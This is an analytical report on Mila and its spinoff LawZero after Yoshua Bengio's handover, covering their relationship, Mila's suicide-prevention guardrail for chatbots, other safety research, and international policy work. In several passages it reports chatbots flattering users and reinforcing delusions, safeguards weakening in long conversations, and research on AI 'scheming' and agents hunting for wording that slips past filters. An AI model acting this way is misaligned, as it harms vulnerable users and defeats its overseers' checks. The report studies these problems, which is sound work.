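When LawZero launched in June 2025, it described Mila as its "operating partner" without defining the term. The term most naturally suggests that Mila would provide practical services such as offices or administration. It does not imply that Mila owns LawZero or directs its research. LawZero may have taken over some of those services as it grew. Patriquin, writing a year after the launch, called LawZero a "spinoff" of Mila.

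When Patriquin described LawZero's offices in July 2026, they were on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in the Mile-Ex neighbourhood. Mila's students and researchers could meet LawZero's team without leaving the building. This arrangement may not last, because a staff of 300 would need far more room than a staff of 40, and some of the new recruits will work in Berlin.

Catherine Saine moved from Mila to LawZero in late 2025 and is its vice-president of development and operations. Justine Gauthier apparently made the same move, but Patriquin confirms only Saine's. Saine told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to build its methods into their products. LawZero began at Mila, and BetaKit reports that many of its researchers have connections to the institute.

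The June 2026 paper has 16 authors. Ten list LawZero as an affiliation, but only three of those, Bengio, Oliver Richardson and Damiano Fornasiere, also list Mila. Bengio's contact address on the paper is his Mila one. Adam Oberman lists McGill University alongside LawZero, and the other six list only LawZero. Mila researchers were therefore still helping to develop Scientist AI's theory a year after LawZero's launch.

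Pisano, Mila's president and CEO, also reportedly sits on LawZero's board, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the offices or Saine's move. A seat would let her hear about LawZero's plans early and vote on them. It would not give Mila control, since she would normally have one vote among several and would have to act in LawZero's interests. She could also face a conflict of interest if both organisations wanted the same grant.

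The public does not always distinguish LawZero from Mila. Be Giant's subtitle credits Mila with building Scientist AI, although the article explains that LawZero is building it. Mila can gain some prestige from this confusion, but it could also get the blame if Scientist AI failed, even though it has little power to prevent that.

### A partner or a competitor?

One could see LawZero as a success for Mila. The institute helped a risky project through about its first year, after which it attracted far more money than a professor's research group normally could. Mila still has its founder on the Scientific Council and a growing safety laboratory in its building.

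A large engineering project would also have fitted badly inside Mila. Scientist AI needs dozens of people working on one design, with someone to assign their work. Nobody at Mila has that authority over its professors, whereas a separate organisation can hire people for the project and direct them.

A less favourable view is that Mila no longer controls its most prominent safety work. This is true in practice, since LawZero can now choose its own staff, funders and commercial partners, and it could sign an agreement with Cohere without asking Mila's Scientific Council. But Mila never had much control over Bengio's research, and it mainly lost the chance to house and staff the project itself.

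LawZero and Mila could compete for donors, but competition seems limited so far. LawZero's first supporters were mostly people and foundations interested in AI safety, who probably would not have given the same money to Mila for general research. Mila could lose more donations for its own safety projects, because donors who want to support safety research in Montreal can now give directly to the organisation Bengio leads and may see less reason to give to Mila as well. Mila could also lose federal money if ministers come to see LawZero as Canada's safety laboratory and treat Mila's safety work as a duplicate.

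Mila and LawZero are more likely to get in each other's way when hiring. Professors are the least affected, because they can work with LawZero while keeping their university posts, as Oberman's two affiliations suggest. New PhD graduates usually leave Mila anyway, often for technology companies, so LawZero may keep some in Montreal who would otherwise have gone to California. Mila is more likely to lose engineers and managers, who already know the building and many of the people, and to whom LawZero can offer a single urgent project with a large budget. Saine's move shows this can happen, though one confirmed departure does little damage to an institute of Mila's size.

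Neither Patriquin nor BetaKit reports a dispute between the two organisations over money or people. This is only modest evidence of harmony, since an annoyed colleague would be unlikely to complain in a profile of a promising new laboratory. Still, the two shared offices and did joint research, so "partner" was the better description at the end of 2026. If LawZero grows from 40 people to several hundred, it will have to recruit heavily in the same city, which could strain the relationship.

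LawZero also depends on Bengio more than Mila does. Mila's professors pursue many research programmes, but nearly all of LawZero's work depends on one, Scientist AI. Bengio proposed the idea, directs LawZero's research and is the first author of the paper that presents the case for Scientist AI's safety. His reputation helped attract the early donors and probably the governments. Ramadori could keep the organisation running if Bengio left, but it is much less clear who would decide what to do if Scientist AI did not work as planned.

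## Research priorities and safety work inside Mila since the handover

Mila's most visible safety project since the handover is a filter meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. It comes from the AI Safety Studio, an applied team that Mila launched in summer 2025, around the time Bengio's research on the loss of human control moved to LawZero. The safety work Mila runs as an institute has more or less shifted from catastrophic risks to present harms since Bengio stopped being director, but Larochelle seems to have had little to do with the change.

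### What Larochelle wants

When Mila appointed him, Larochelle told BetaKit that he wanted to keep the quality of its research high, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new startups. Safety was not among these priorities. He was excited that the federal government wanted more businesses to adopt AI, which he called "a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy".

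Two months into the job, he told Hemmadi that he was encouraging more research on "AI and x", where x is another field such as ecology or medicine. He does some of this research himself. With the doctoral student Mélisande Teng and the ecologist Etienne Laliberté, he has worked on models that use drone footage to count the trees in a forest and identify their species. The models could help monitor forests planted to absorb carbon, a business with a reputation for fraud. Laliberté has since founded a startup, Rubisco AI, to sell the technology.

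Larochelle reasons that AI has become much easier to use. When he was a student in the early 2000s, researchers had to build their models from scratch and work out how to make them run. Now they can often make progress by collecting specialised data, on trees or proteins for example, and feeding it into an existing system, so the scarce skill is knowing both AI and the subject being studied.

Under Bengio, Mila's professors had already chosen to do a lot of the kind of research that Larochelle is encouraging. Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024*, which Bengio co-signed, features an insect-monitoring platform and a project on detecting heart disease in women. It also describes a paper in which David Rolnick, a Mila professor who works on climate, argued that researchers should design more algorithms around particular real-world problems.

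He also wants universities to work on scientific problems that companies neglect while they scale up their existing models. He gave Hemmadi two examples. One is training AI with much less energy, which suits academics because they cannot afford as much computing power as companies. The other is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new experience after its initial training.

Progress on either problem could make safety harder. Cheaper training would let more people, including careless ones, build powerful systems, and a system that kept learning after release could change after testers had approved it. Bengio has worried about this kind of progress since 2023, but Larochelle described the two problems to Hemmadi simply as missing "scientific foundational ingredients".

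Open science, his other main theme, has since become a larger part of Mila's work. In September 2026, Mila announced an initiative with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to build trustworthy open-source AI (Mila, 2026). *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the federal government had also given Mila responsibility for open-source AI. Outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults, but its developer cannot recall it once people have downloaded it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Openness is therefore most clearly good for safety when the model is too weak to do serious damage.

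Larochelle's early statements about safety were brief and general. He told BetaKit that Mila would play a big role in "nurturing that technology the right way", and told Hemmadi that he was keen to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption. World Press Freedom Canada's *Quebec's Mila intelligence institute marries AI research and the public good* says Mila's duty includes limiting AI's "short- and long-term risks", but the wording is the organisation's, not Larochelle's. Neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi reports that he dismissed the possibility of humans losing control of AI or called it a priority.

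### Where safety sits in Mila's published priorities

Mila's website still listed six strategic priorities in November 2026: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. Mila's *Strategic Priorities* puts safety under responsible AI rather than under its own heading. The responsible AI priority aims to make algorithms "safer, fairer and more trustworthy".

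Mila's *Responsible AI* mostly discusses bias, privacy and models that confidently state falsehoods. It mentions research on "aligning and controlling AI systems" in part of one sentence. It lists more than 90 members as working on responsible AI, including Rolnick and Tal Arbel, who is best known for medical imaging, so being listed is weak evidence of how much someone works on safety.

This emphasis predates the handover. In April 2024, about a year after Bengio changed his mind and while he was still in charge of research, Mila described its research agenda as led by a commitment to responsible AI. Its AI for Humanity team already employed specialists in ethics and governance, and Mila had helped create the Montreal Declaration in 2018. Bengio's new concerns did not lead Mila to rewrite its agenda around catastrophic risk.

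The opening letters of Mila's annual reports changed after the handover. In November 2024, Bengio, Pisano and Boivin wrote that Mila was "at the forefront of research into the safety of AI systems". A year later, Larochelle signed in Bengio's place in *Leading in a New Era*, the report for 2024–25. That letter lists LawZero's launch and the International AI Safety Report among the year's achievements, but the plans it announces are for more startups and AI literacy.

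Such letters are weak evidence about research, because institutes write them partly for funders, and the federal government had become much more interested in AI adoption. Mila still gave safety a prominent place in its exhibit at the ALL IN conference in September 2025. The exhibit showed eight areas of impact, and "trustworthy models", meaning reliable and safe ones, came second after scientific breakthroughs.

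### The AI Safety Studio

Mila launched three studios in 2025, for safety, climate and "AI for Humanity". They employ people with engineering and design skills to turn research into tools that others can use. In University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, Simona Gandrabur, who heads the AI Safety Studio, described its mission as practical, "with deliverables and impact objectives". The studio lets Mila run safety projects without asking professors to change their research.

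Gandrabur also chose the Studio's first subject, the harm chatbots can do to their users' mental health. She joined Mila in the summer of 2025 and proposed that the team pivot to this problem. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target "AI psychosis" amid concerns about chatbots' mental health impact*.

The problem was in the news at the time. The family of Adam Raine, an American teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Other users had developed what journalists call "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user's delusions until they lose touch with reality. Gandrabur blamed this partly on how companies train the models. A model that learns to keep people engaged may flatter them and repeat their beliefs back to them.

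Mila (2025) announced the suicide-prevention project on 10 October, World Mental Health Day. The Studio had a year to produce guardrails that would detect dangerous conversations, block harmful replies and direct users to public health services. It also planned to test how chatbots behave over many exchanges and to research how to align language models with human values. The money came from a body Mila called the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", presumably the federal government's Canadian AI Safety Institute.

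In March 2026 Mila held a week-long national hackathon with Bell Canada, the computing company Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, a counselling service for young people. Participants were to design and test safeguards, and to use artificially written conversations to provoke risky behaviour from chatbots (Mila, 2026). Kids Help Phone reported that 78% of the young people who text it had shared something they had never told anyone else. Young people may tell chatbots similar things with no trained person reading the messages.

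*Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, by Lee, Chassé and colleagues, describes one team's entry. The team deliberately tried to make the service's virtual assistant fail and found five ways it did. They traced all five to the assistant expressing empathy without systematically assessing whether somebody was at immediate risk.

The hackathon drew hundreds of participants, according to ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons*. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that publishes free safety software. It became the Studio's partner in June 2026, and the two released a beta version of Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail on 9 July, about three months before the Studio's year ended.

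#### How the guardrail works

Companies already train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but these protections can weaken during long conversations. The Studio's guardrail is a separate model, so it stays the same even if a user talks the chatbot out of its rules. The developer's software can send the chatbot's replies to the guardrail before showing them to the user. If the guardrail flags a reply, the developer can block it or show something safer, such as a crisis line number.

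The guardrail is a classifier based on BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT turns a passage into numbers that represent each word in the context of the others, and an added layer uses those numbers to sort passages into categories. The Studio trained its version to recognise replies that encourage suicide or self-harm, or that give instructions for it. The classifier can flag some replies that avoid obvious vocabulary, because it responds to patterns of meaning as well as to particular words.

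The model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, so a company with little money could use it. Developers can choose how cautious it is. A stricter setting catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* offers the model for free, along with the prompts that generated its synthetic training examples, so others can adapt the method to new languages.

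The beta does less than the Studio promised in October. It flags harmful replies but does not suggest better ones, and it leaves the developer to send users to public health services. It also reads only the chatbot's replies, one at a time. Mila (2026) hopes it will catch replies that handle a young person's distress without enough care. This is difficult without seeing what the young person wrote, because a reply like "That sounds like a good plan" could be harmless or terrible depending on the message it answers.

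#### What the tests show

ROOST published two results. The first came from 1,200 synthetic examples that the developers had kept out of the training data, on which the classifier had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

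An F1 of 0.99 means that neither precision nor recall can be below 0.98. On a smaller set of examples that people wrote in indirect and coded language, recall fell to about 0.89, so the classifier missed roughly one harmful reply in nine.

The second result is more useful. The synthetic test examples probably resemble the synthetic training examples, so a high score on them mainly shows that the classifier learned what its developers trained it to detect. The handwritten cases are closer to the language that general-purpose filters tend to miss. ROOST reports that the guardrail consistently had better recall than such filters on suicide assistance, so it is probably worth using alongside them despite these misses.

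Neither test measures how often the guardrail would raise false alarms in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rare. Suppose one chatbot reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 replies, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one harmful reply. A false alarm could also do damage by interrupting sensible support. The Studio planned to judge the project after a year by how many dangerous situations it correctly filtered and its rate of false positives. Both are good measures, but they require data from real conversations, which Gandrabur has called the hardest thing to get.

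Long conversations are a more basic problem. The people who developed delusions had often talked to a chatbot for months, and a chatbot could reinforce a delusion even if none of its replies looked dangerous by itself. The guardrail would miss this, though Mila and ROOST plan later versions that check whole conversations and users' messages.

Such a classifier is feasible. *MindGuard* (2026), from the health company Sword Health, describes one that classifies each user message using the whole conversation so far. General-purpose filters often misclassify a therapeutic discussion as an emergency, for example when a user mentions a past crisis or somebody else's, and the earlier messages can show which it is.

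The beta is therefore a useful extra check against a narrow danger, but it would do little about AI psychosis. Gandrabur fairly called it "not a finished answer".

### Safety research by other Mila professors

Several Mila professors besides Bengio work on alignment or on the behaviour of AI agents. The clearest case is David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, who leads a project in IVADO's safety group to replicate findings on AI "scheming", in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Scheming is central to concerns about losing control of AI, and replication helps show whether a striking result may depend on how one team set up its test.

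Krueger also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 consensus paper, with Bengio, Hinton and others. It warned that autonomous AI could cause "an irreversible loss of human control" and argued that both safety research and governance were lagging. He shares many of Bengio's concerns but has his own professorship and research chair.

IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* lists 12 projects in the safety group, and Bengio is part of two. One develops generative models for symbolic models, and the other develops efficient ways to estimate the probabilities of different explanations for data. The second is close to the mathematics of Scientist AI.

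The other ten projects do not involve Bengio. In one, Gauthier Gidel, Aaron Courville, Chris Pal and Siva Reddy study how attackers, including other AI agents, can exploit AI agents that browse the web. In another, Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh and Pal try to make language models' explanations of their answers more accurately reflect how the models reached those answers. LawZero faces a similar problem with its Predictor.

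IVADO organises this group rather than Mila, but most of the professors in it belong to both institutions. The group studies present harms, such as biased language models, together with possible future ones, such as agents that deceive people.

*Leading in a New Era* describes several safety-related studies from 2025 that Bengio did not co-write. In one, Praneet Suresh, Jack Stanley, Sonia Joseph, Luca Scimeca and Danilo Bzdok investigated why AI models hallucinate. When they gave models degraded or meaningless inputs, the models still activated internal "concept units", finding structure that was not there. They also found that identifying and neutralising these units could stop false outputs before they reached the user.

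Most filters, including the Studio's guardrail, check only a model's inputs or outputs. The hallucination study looked inside the model for the cause of hallucinations, and similar methods might someday help researchers detect deception. That would be harder because deception, unlike hallucination, involves concealment.

In the other study, Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and AJung Moon examined nearly 800 measures that researchers use to evaluate the ethics of AI systems. Most were about fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and covered only a model or its outputs. Few dealt with how the parts of a system interact or how a fault leads to harm. Moon, an engineer at McGill, now develops ways to test AI-powered robots as whole systems before anyone uses them, as the aviation industry does with aircraft, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious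 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

None of the studies Mila chose for that report is about catastrophic risk, possibly because its communications staff preferred results that are easy to explain. The clearest catastrophic-risk research from Mila's members in 2026 is the June paper on Scientist AI, which Bengio led. Adam Oberman, an associate member of Mila, is a co-author.

Mila therefore has professors who could continue alignment research without Bengio, but fewer of them focus on catastrophic risk. Krueger would clearly continue that work, while most of the others study problems that are relevant to catastrophic risk but not mainly about it.

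### Did Mila turn from catastrophic risks to present harms?

Until 2025, Mila housed a team devoted to catastrophic risk. Bengio launched the team, Safe AI for Humanity, in June 2024 to develop AI that is safe by design. It almost certainly became LawZero, which has the same aim. According to its 2024–25 accounts, Mila spent about C$2.6 million on LawZero, compared with C$54.7 million on everything else.

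That team has left, and the AI Safety Studio is now the main safety programme that Mila runs itself. In this sense, Mila's own safety work has moved towards present harms, but the research on catastrophic risk has continued at LawZero with far more money.

The order of events makes it unlikely that Larochelle caused the change:

| Date | Event | Scientific director |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Bengio launches Safe AI for Humanity | Bengio |
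| February 2025 | AI for Humanity studio begins a project for families of autistic children | Bengio |
| June 2025 | LawZero launches as a separate nonprofit | Charlin (interim) |
| Summer 2025 | AI Safety Studio starts, and Gandrabur proposes the work on chatbots | Charlin (interim) |
| October 2025 | Mila announces the suicide-prevention project | Larochelle |
| July 2026 | Mila and ROOST release the guardrail | Larochelle |

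At least one studio seems to have been at work before Bengio stepped down, since Mila announced the suicide-prevention project less than six weeks after Larochelle took over. The project was not Larochelle's idea, though he could have stopped it and evidently chose not to.

Bengio's decision to found LawZero explains more about Mila's safety work since the handover than the change of director does. If he had stayed on as director, a project of LawZero's size would probably still have left Mila, and the news about chatbots and suicide would still have given Gandrabur a reason to work on that problem.

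Bengio does not seem to have objected to the Studio's work either. He appears with Pisano and the ROOST team in the photograph that Mila published with the guardrail. He probably would not have posed for it if he thought the project was a distraction, but we can't infer from it what he thinks of the Studio's priorities.

Larochelle may still affect safety research at Mila in the longer term. His enthusiasm for startups and "AI and x" could draw students to ecology or medicine who might otherwise have chosen alignment. The people he admits as members will matter more than anything he inherited. Whether Mila gains or loses professors like Krueger over the next few years will be a better test of his influence.

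### The case for each emphasis

Present harms have identifiable victims, such as a family that has lost a child after months of chatbot conversations. Recognizing these harms doesn't require a forecast about superhuman AI. Researchers can also test their solutions by counting the dangerous replies they catch and the false alarms they raise. LawZero has no comparable way to check the quantities in its safety theorem.

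This kind of work also suits Mila. A small team built the guardrail's first version in less than a year, using little computing power. Clinicians and crisis lines helped, and a technology company might have found them harder to recruit.

Lawsuits from families may already give AI companies strong reasons to fix these problems, but the companies also profit when people keep talking to their chatbots. A filter from an organization that does not profit this way is therefore useful. Small developers, which may have no safety staff, can use Mila's guardrail for free.

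The argument for working on catastrophic risk is that the harm would be very large and irreversible. Society can learn from the harm a faulty chatbot causes and improve the next one, but it might not get a second chance after losing control of a system more capable than its makers. Safety methods could also take many years to develop, so researchers need to begin before the danger is obvious. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows exactly what such systems will be like, so some of today's research may be useless for them.

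The two kinds of work overlap because LawZero's first planned product is also a guardrail, and the Studio is learning how to build such checks and where they fail. The Studio's classifier misses some coded language, and an AI agent could be far more persistent than the people who wrote the test examples in searching for wording that gets past it. This experience is a reason for LawZero to test its own guardrail against determined opponents before relying on it.

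Experience with chatbots will not settle the harder safety questions. A filter for suicidal content can learn from examples because people already know what a harmful reply looks like, but a guardrail against a capable, deceptive agent may have to recognise a plan that nobody has seen before.

It seems reasonable for the Studio to concentrate on present harms while LawZero works on catastrophic ones, since the two need different skills and Mila would gain little by building a smaller copy of LawZero. But if Scientist AI fails, Montreal will need people who have been trying other approaches, and Mila's professors are well placed to try them. So far Mila has built a studio for chatbot safety and programmes for startups, while professors who study problems like scheming rely mostly on their own grants and on IVADO. Larochelle could help them at little expense by admitting more researchers in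 the field and encouraging students to work in it.

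## International reports, policy work and partnerships

Governments and international bodies still turn to Bengio for advice on AI risk, mostly as an individual. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a new scientific panel at the United Nations. In the autumn of 2026, the UN Security Council asked him to brief it on AI incidents. The UN panel appointment and the briefing request both came after he stepped down as Mila's scientific director.

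Mila provides staff for some of this work. In its own name, it trains policy specialists, hosts foreign delegations and signs research agreements, mostly on subjects other than catastrophic risk.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

World leaders called for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They wanted governments to have a shared body of evidence about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), the UK government commissioned the work, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mila does not own or publish the report.

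Bengio (2024) presented the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team issued two short "Key Updates" between the full editions, in October and November 2025, because the technology was changing too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees then commented on a combined draft. The writers considered these comments but had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a finding.

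In his foreword to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the UK government for its operational support and wrote that its agreement to "complete independence" for the scientists had been important to him.

As chair, Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and oversees it from beginning to end. This gives him more say over the text than he had over research at Mila. But the report does not necessarily represent his views, and it recommends no policies.

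The report's influence also depends on which governments take part. Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition, including the United States, which sent an official from its Department of Commerce. In their summary of the second edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) counted 29 countries, and the United States is the one missing from the list. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the country's absence probably matters much more to the report than who chairs Mila's Scientific Council.

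The second edition is also narrower. The first dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as loss of control. After consulting widely, the team focused the second on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. This brought the report that Bengio chairs closer to catastrophic risk, while Mila's own safety team was moving towards present harms.

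### What changed between the two editions

The later editions of the report list no LawZero staff as contributors besides Bengio, who gives it as one of his affiliations. This suggests that he did not take the report's day-to-day work with him to LawZero.

| Edition | Bengio's affiliations | Secretariat | Other contributors from Mila |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Université de Montréal, Mila | 8 from the UK institute, 2 from Mila | Sören Mindermann (scientific lead), Danielle Goldfarb (writer) |
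| October 2025 (first Key Update) | Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila | 9 from the UK institute, 5 from Mila | Shalaleh Rismani (writer) |
| February 2026 | Université de Montréal, LawZero, Mila | 9 from the UK institute, 5 from Mila | Shalaleh Rismani (core writer), Sören Mindermann (adviser during planning) |

Mila's share of the secretariat grew after the handover. Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme, Mila's policy vice-president, worked on the first edition. By October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil had joined them. All five were still in the secretariat in February 2026. A list of names doesn't measure hours worked, and someone at LawZero may have helped informally, but Mila clearly did not hand over its part of the secretariat.

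Mila lost the scientific lead. Mindermann held that post for the first edition and was the contact for questions about its content. Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing of the second. Mindermann advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became a consultant to the team. By August 2026 he was at the University of Cambridge.

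Mindermann's move to an advisory role looks like ordinary rotation. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, the lead writer of the first edition, became an adviser at the same time, although he held no post at Mila. Planning for the new edition had also begun the month before Bengio stepped down as scientific director.

Mila still had a researcher, Rismani, among the four core writers in 2026. Rismani also co-wrote the 2025 study of AI ethics measures. Two Mila professors, AJung Moon and Siva Reddy, were among the informal reviewers.

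Mila's part in the report probably depends on Bengio being the report's chair rather than Mila's scientific director, because it would be odd for a Montreal institute to help run a British government secretariat if the chair worked elsewhere. If he stepped down as chair, the UK government could appoint somebody else and the report could continue, but Mila's five staff on the project would have much less reason to stay involved. Donors had also given Mila money specifically for Bengio's international work, and might not have funded another chair's.

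Mila has not always clearly distinguished its role from Bengio's. In the opening letter of its 2024–25 impact report, Mila's leaders accurately wrote that the institute had contributed to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but later in the document Mila took credit for "chairing" it. That claim was understandable for the January 2025 edition, when Bengio, the chair, was Mila's scientific director and the scientific lead also worked there, but it would be hard to justify for the second edition.

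### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar purpose to the Safety Report but a broader membership and a permanent mandate. In March 2025, the month Bengio stepped down, Mila published recommendations on how the panel should work. It wanted rules to protect scientific rigour and limit industry participation, and it wanted the panel to produce science that policymakers could use.

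The General Assembly set up the panel later that year. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years and "in their personal capacity", as Secretary-General António Guterres put it in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. According to the UN, the members elected Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March.

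The panel is independent, as Mila's paper advised, but that doesn't show the paper had much effect. Almost anyone designing a scientific panel would want it to be independent, and the UN must have heard the same advice from many others.

Ressa and Bengio released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. According to Mila's summary, one of its main findings is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel left out military uses of AI, and it considered the evidence on AI's environmental footprint and wider economic effects too uneven for firm conclusions. Like the Safety Report, the preliminary report makes no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs did not want politics to compromise the science.

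Members serve in a personal capacity, so the seat belongs to Bengio and Mila could not send Larochelle in his place. Several people from the Mila community contributed to the preliminary report, and Mila presents the project as an example of its commitment to independent research. That is partly fair, but the members elected Bengio almost a year after he had left the director's post.

The panel plans another report for a meeting in New York in May 2027, so Bengio has taken on a second recurring international assessment while directing LawZero's research. This workload makes his wish to give up Mila's administrative duties easy to understand.

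### Policy work under Mila's own name

Mila launched its AI Policy Fellowship in August 2025, between Bengio's departure as director and Larochelle's arrival. It chose 13 people from universities, companies, government and civil society, and paired them with its researchers for six-month projects. Some of the projects concern safety, including one on who is accountable when several AI systems interact and another on designing safer chatbots for young people's mental health, which is also the AI Safety Studio's subject.

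Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global* (2025) gives two examples of the pairing. Alesia Zhuk, a legal researcher from Spain, worked with Catherine Régis and Laurent Charlin, Mila's former interim director, on the use of AI in international courts. Maartje Nugteren, a policy specialist from Belgium, worked with Damiano Fornasiere and Matt McDermott on gaps in how the EU's AI Act covers interactions between AI agents.

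Fornasiere also helped write LawZero's June 2026 paper on Scientist AI, so the fellowship can connect people who write rules with people who study catastrophic risk without Bengio having to introduce them. The programme is still small, and its first policy note was about quantum technology and AI.

Mila also runs AI Insights for Policymakers with CIFAR. Since 2024, the programme has connected more than 20 public bodies and civil society groups with AI researchers who can answer their questions. For the Department of Canadian Heritage, Mila brought experts together to discuss how AI companies should treat cultural works in their training data. It also helped start an assembly in which 100 young Canadians were to debate AI policy.

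In December 2025, IVADO (2025) announced that it would hold a summer school on responsible AI and human rights in Mexico City in May 2026 with Mila and CINVESTAV, a Mexican public research centre. It was to be the school's first edition abroad.

The focus on rights and fairness began before the handover. In November 2024, while Bengio was still scientific director, Mila and CEIMIA released a long report on gender equality in AI for the Global Partnership on AI's responsible AI group, which Bengio had once led. They consulted over 200 people from more than 50 countries for it. Mila's policy staff were already doing plenty of work on issues other than losing control of AI, and they have continued it.

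Régis, a professor at the Université de Montréal, became co-chair of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, which brings together experts from several countries. This appointment is closer to Bengio's concerns, and it gives Mila's members a say in national safety research through someone other than its founder.

#### Prud'homme and the word "safety"

Prud'homme, a lawyer, connects most of this work. According to Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme*, he is an expert member of AI networks at the OECD, the UN and UNESCO, and in 2023 he co-led a book on AI governance that Mila published with UNESCO. He also co-led the gender equality project. Mila would keep these contacts if Bengio left entirely, though Prud'homme also works on the Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

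Prud'homme's title still included safety after Larochelle became director. His Mila profile, which lists a publication from October 2025, gives a French title that translates as vice-president for public policy, safety and global affairs. *Benjamin Prud'homme*, an undated biography from the British research programme RAi UK, gives almost the same title in English.

### Missions and delegations

Pisano, Mila's chief executive, did much of the institute's travelling in 2025. She went to France several times, the last time for VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris where Canada was the guest of honour. Mila sent 12 people, who met President Emmanuel Macron and France's AI minister, among others. In Italy, Pisano joined a Vatican working group on AI and humankind and spoke to people connected with the Leonardo supercomputer.

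Bengio also visited South Korea to look for possible partners for Mila, particularly in robotics. Robotics has little to do with his safety research, so he was evidently still willing to promote Mila's wider interests. In September 2025 he went to Rome, where he met Pope Leo XIV and discussed the risks of human-level AI at a Vatican-sponsored summit.

Mila also received international delegations. It counted about two a month in its impact report and "dozens" over the year in its December review. The King and Queen of Sweden came to Montreal in November with more than 80 business representatives. In December Mila received ministers from Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, who were in the city for a G7 meeting.

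These visits show that visitors still wanted to be seen at Mila after it changed directors. They are weaker evidence that visitors would come without Bengio, since he was Mila's founder and still its advisor, and LawZero was in the same building. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, spoke on the panel for the Swedish visit. A delegation interested in safety could see both organisations in one afternoon. The G7 ministers did not have to make a special trip.

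Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Mila in August 2025, shortly before Larochelle officially started as scientific director. Mila's account of the visit included a photograph of Carney, Larochelle and the professor Glen Berseth, so the institute was apparently already introducing Larochelle to the people he would need to know.

### What Mila's agreements cover

Between late 2025 and October 2026, Mila announced at least five partnerships with organisations that are based abroad or work internationally. Safety is most explicit in the partnership with the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in the United Arab Emirates. Mila listed AI safety as one of the fields for joint research, after large language models, energy, robotics and quantum technologies. According to Mila, TII will also open a corporate laboratory inside Mila so that researchers from both can work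 together every day. The staffing of that laboratory will be better evidence of how much safety research the two do than Mila's list of fields.

In April 2026, Mila signed a memorandum of understanding with RISE, a Swedish research organisation, covering forestry, mining and energy (Mila, 2026). The partners want to explore ways of giving AI agents more autonomy while paying attention to trustworthiness and climate impact.

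Given Bengio's worries about AI agents, one would not expect this agreement from an institute that followed his priorities. An agent that helps to run a mine is much less worrying than one that can do almost any job on a computer, but methods for making agents more independent can spread from one use to another.

The partnership with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is more useful for safety. Academics who study how advanced models deceive or fail need access to such models, and few universities could afford to build their own. In July 2026 Mila (2026) announced that its researchers would get access to Anthropic's models. In return, Anthropic gets contact with them and with the companies around Mila. The partnership's subjects include responsible AI, health and sustainability.

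On 17 September 2026, Mila announced an initiative with Mozilla on trustworthy open-source AI, which comes with new investment. Trustworthiness can include safety, but it can equally mean privacy or letting users see how a system works. On 8 October, Mila (2026) announced an agreement with Inria that is meant to strengthen AI research cooperation between Canada and France.

At least three of these partnerships seem to have come from the ordinary diplomacy of Mila's executives. The agreement with TII followed a mission to the Emirates with Carney, the one with RISE came five months after the Swedish royal visit, and the one with Inria followed Pisano's repeated trips to France. The timing doesn't prove that any of these meetings led to an agreement, but it suggests that Mila can find partners without an introduction from Bengio.

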